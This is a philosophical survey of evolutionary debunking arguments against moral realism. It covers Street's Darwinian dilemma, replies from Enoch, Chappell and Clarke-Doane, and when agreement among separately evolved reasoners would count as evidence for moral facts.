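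He also points out that you have to combine a truth ratio with what you already believed. Suppose an urn holds 99 red marbles and one green one, and your colour vision is 90 per cent reliable in a dim room. If you draw a marble that looks green, the probability that it is green is only about 1 in 12. Sinhababu thinks we have so little other evidence about morality that our confidence should usually move close to the truth ratio. But an error theorist starts out thinking that any moral fact is very unlikely, like drawing the green marble from that urn. She can accept all the psychology and still think that introspection has probably misled us.

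### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Natural selection may give us a reason to distrust all our moral beliefs at once. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach would have been more likely to die before reproducing. People almost everywhere think they should put their own children before strangers' children and return favours, which is what we would expect if selection had favoured values that helped our ancestors to reproduce.

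Street thinks we inherit simple tendencies rather than finished moral judgements, such as the pull a chimpanzee seems to feel towards helping another that has groomed it, and that our judgements develop from these tendencies. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs they didn't father, our considered opinions about infanticide would probably be different. She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative, and makes her argument conditional on the outline being right.

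A realist has to say whether these evolutionary pressures had anything to do with the moral truth. If they didn't, Street says, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. The realist may answer that we can correct our values by reflecting on them. Street replies that we can only test some evaluative judgements against others, so if most of them were mistaken from the start, we would mostly be testing mistaken judgements against other mistaken ones.

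Alternatively, the realist can say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, just as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better, namely that moral judgements helped our ancestors by getting them to act in useful ways, whether or not the judgements were true. Judging that you should return a favour may have helped by getting people to return favours, much as the reflex to pull your hand away from something hot helped by preventing burns. Knowing about fires and predators helps us avoid injury, but irreducible moral truths can't injure us, so it is harder to see how recognising them would help. The simpler hypothesis also explains our tendency to treat outsiders worse than our own group, which many people now think is a mistake.

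Street's own view avoids the dilemma. If what is valuable for us depends on our evaluative attitudes, the relation between the two is no coincidence, whatever produced the attitudes.

Realists have replied to both parts. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) argues that the main objections to the idea that we evolved to track moral truths fail. Another possible reply is that goodness is a natural property and that natural selection favoured noticing it. Street answers that the same problem arises for our opinion about *which* natural property is goodness, because that opinion has an evolutionary history too. T. M. Scanlon's realism doesn't require tracking, since he thinks that each subject matter has its own standards of truth. *Reason monolithism* (2023) agrees that this avoids Street's dilemma but argues that it faces another version of the dilemma.

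Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, thinks the real challenge for realists is to explain why our normative beliefs match the normative truths. He assumes that survival is generally good. Selection favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors survive, so our beliefs tend to recommend things that really are good. The beliefs and the truths match without either causing the other, as two clocks do when someone has set them to the same time.

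Enoch's explanation assumes that survival is good, which is one of the beliefs in question. He could answer that nobody can explain why eyesight is reliable without using facts learned by looking. But a Dalek whose ancestors flourished by exterminating others could give the same kind of explanation, starting from the assumption that extermination is good. If we already know that survival is good, Enoch has explained how evolution could have led us to the truth, but his explanation can't help us find out whether we or the Daleks are right.

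Chappell thinks realists should worry less about evolution in particular. If moral truths have no effects, they didn't cause our beliefs, whether the cause was natural selection, a good education or a head injury. He holds that people with the right kind of psychology can have moral knowledge, however they came to have that psychology.

*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a class handout, describes how some philosophers answer Street with the parity argument. They argue that selection also shaped our sense of good evidence, so if evolution gives us a reason to reject realism about what we should do, it gives us the same reason to reject realism about what we should believe.

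### A reasoner that did not evolve

A reasoner wouldn't discover moral facts just because it had no evolutionary history to distort its judgments. Street's point about reflection applies to any reasoner, because one with no evaluative assumptions would have nothing to reflect with. If a designer supplied those assumptions, they depend on the designer's values, which have a history of their own. If they came from an accident, the reasoner would need luck for them to be right.

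Such a reasoner might lack our habit of favouring relatives and despising outsiders. We already think that some of this is prejudice, so by our standards it would be better placed than we are. It might also lack our horror of suffering. Whether it had escaped a bias or lost an ability depends on whether suffering is bad, which we can't settle by looking at where the reasoner came from. On Chappell's view, it would know more than we do if its psychology happened to be better, and otherwise its position would be different from ours but no better.

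### Clarke-Doane on morality and mathematics

Mathematics seems to be the best comparison for ethics, because numbers, like moral facts, don't seem to have effects, and we still know that 7 is prime. Scanlon thinks we discover both mathematical and moral truths just by thinking about the subject in the right way. His mathematical example is the axiom that for any two sets there is a set whose only members are those two. Thinking about extreme pain might similarly show us that it is bad for whoever feels it.

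According to *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, Clarke-Doane thinks the common objection that mathematicians agree and moralists don't is exaggerated. Experts disagree about the foundational axioms of mathematics, which most other people may not even understand. Everyone accepts that 7 is prime, but he also knows of nobody, apart from error theorists, who denies that it is wrong to burn babies for fun.

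Evolution also seems to have shaped our beliefs about arithmetic and morality differently. An ancestor who saw two lions enter a cave and one leave, and concluded that the cave was empty, probably left few descendants. So it seems that if arithmetic had been different, our beliefs about it would have been different too, whereas we would have thought it good to look after our children whether or not it was.

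Clarke-Doane replies that basic moral truths are necessary. If it is good to look after children, it is good in every possible world, so there is no possible world where we are wrong to think so. We can still conceive of the moral truths being different, but we can conceive of the mathematical truths being different too, and he thinks our mathematical beliefs would have stayed the same if they were. This is plausible, since the ancestor needed to know that there was still a lion in the cave, and it isn't clear that he needed any facts about the number one.

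Another test is whether our beliefs could *easily* have been false, and Clarke-Doane thinks ethics and mathematics do equally well on it. If the moral truths couldn't have been different, our moral beliefs could easily have been false only if we could easily have had different ones, and Street's example of the lions suggests that perhaps we could.

The comparison with mathematics also raises a difficulty for realists. Euclid's geometry allows exactly one parallel to a given line through a given point, while other geometries allow none or many. Mathematicians don't have to decide which geometry is correct, because each is true of its own kind of space. If ethics were like this, Eklund's "ought" and "ought\*" could both pick out objective facts, and we would still have to decide which to act on.

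Clarke-Doane develops this problem in his comments on Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025). Williamson argues that we often state mind-independent truths when we talk about value, and that we know many of them. Clarke-Doane agrees, but calls such realism "cheap". On Williamson's view, there are so many properties that any normative word like "good" corresponds to one. How we use the word determines which property it refers to, but not which things have that property.

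Street imagines two communities that use the word "good" for different natural properties, and argues that neither could accuse the other of a mistake. Williamson replies that both may still be stating mind-independent truths. He adds that they could disagree about whose word marks the more natural distinction, the one that corresponds better to the divisions in the world itself.

Clarke-Doane accepts the first reply but thinks the difficulty is about action. Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five, and ought\* not to. A single person could know both facts and still have to decide what to do. This difficulty, unlike the problem of Bad Guy, doesn't depend on what anyone's words refer to. It also remains if "ought" picks out the more natural property. Eklund points out that if one community's word "tasty" picked out a more natural property than another's, that wouldn't mean its members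 had better taste in food.

A realist might insist that knowing what you ought to do is settling what to do. Clarke-Doane replies that if "settling" is a factual relation, there is also an alternative relation, settling\*, and the problem returns. If it means forming an intention, then deliberation ends with an intention rather than another fact.

This leaves Williamson's realism intact, because Clarke-Doane stipulates that we really ought to kill the one. People may also rarely get stuck in the way Clarke-Doane describes, since most who conclude that they ought to take the job in Leeds don't go on to wonder about ought\*. Clarke-Doane can say that this is because they have already committed themselves to acting on ought rather than ought\*. So if realism requires this little, a sane reasoner might discover mind-independent moral facts without much difficulty, but would still have to decide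 what to do.

### When agreement would be evidence

Suppose we contacted an alien species whose philosophers also think cruelty is wrong. How strongly their agreement would support the existence of mind-independent moral facts depends on how likely they would be to agree with us even if there were no such facts.

Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that careful reflection gives reasoners access to moral facts, including the wrongness of cruelty. You think alien philosophers would be 90 per cent likely to condemn cruelty if it does, and 5 per cent likely if it doesn't. Learning that they do condemn it should raise your 10 per cent to 67. If the philosophers were instead from another continent, they would share our ancestors, so you might have thought they were 80 per cent likely to condemn cruelty even if reflection gave no access to moral facts. Their condemnation should then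 raise your 10 per cent only to 11. Similarly, ten newspapers that print the same agency report aren't much better evidence than one.

Agreement between reasoners with separate ancestry isn't always enough to show that they discovered a moral fact. Octopuses and humans evolved similar eyes separately because both needed to navigate by light. Social species might likewise come to condemn cruelty separately because groups whose members torment each other tend to fall apart. Perhaps they would have discovered only that cooperation is useful. (A realist who thinks wrongness consists in such facts could count this as a moral discovery.) It would be stronger evidence if a reasoner that had never needed allies condemned cruelty to animals that couldn't retaliate.

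Agreement is also better evidence when natural selection would have led us to expect the opposite. If societies with no contact had each concluded that outsiders matter as much as neighbours, and had gained nothing by it, their shared ancestry wouldn't easily explain the agreement. Street could still say that they had tested one inherited value against another, and had done so in similar ways because they were similar creatures.

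We would have to check that the aliens' word meant "wrong" and not something else that guides their actions. It would be easy to check that a word meant "prime", because we could send them 1,957 and see whether they divided it by 19.

Disagreement doesn't directly refute robust realism because, as Enoch points out, realists claim only that some moral truths are objective. But it can be evidence against our having access to those truths. If the aliens approved of cruelty, your 10 per cent should fall to about 1. A realist can avoid this by saying, as Chappell might, that she never expected creatures with such a different psychology to see what we see. But then she couldn't treat their agreement with us as strong support for her view.
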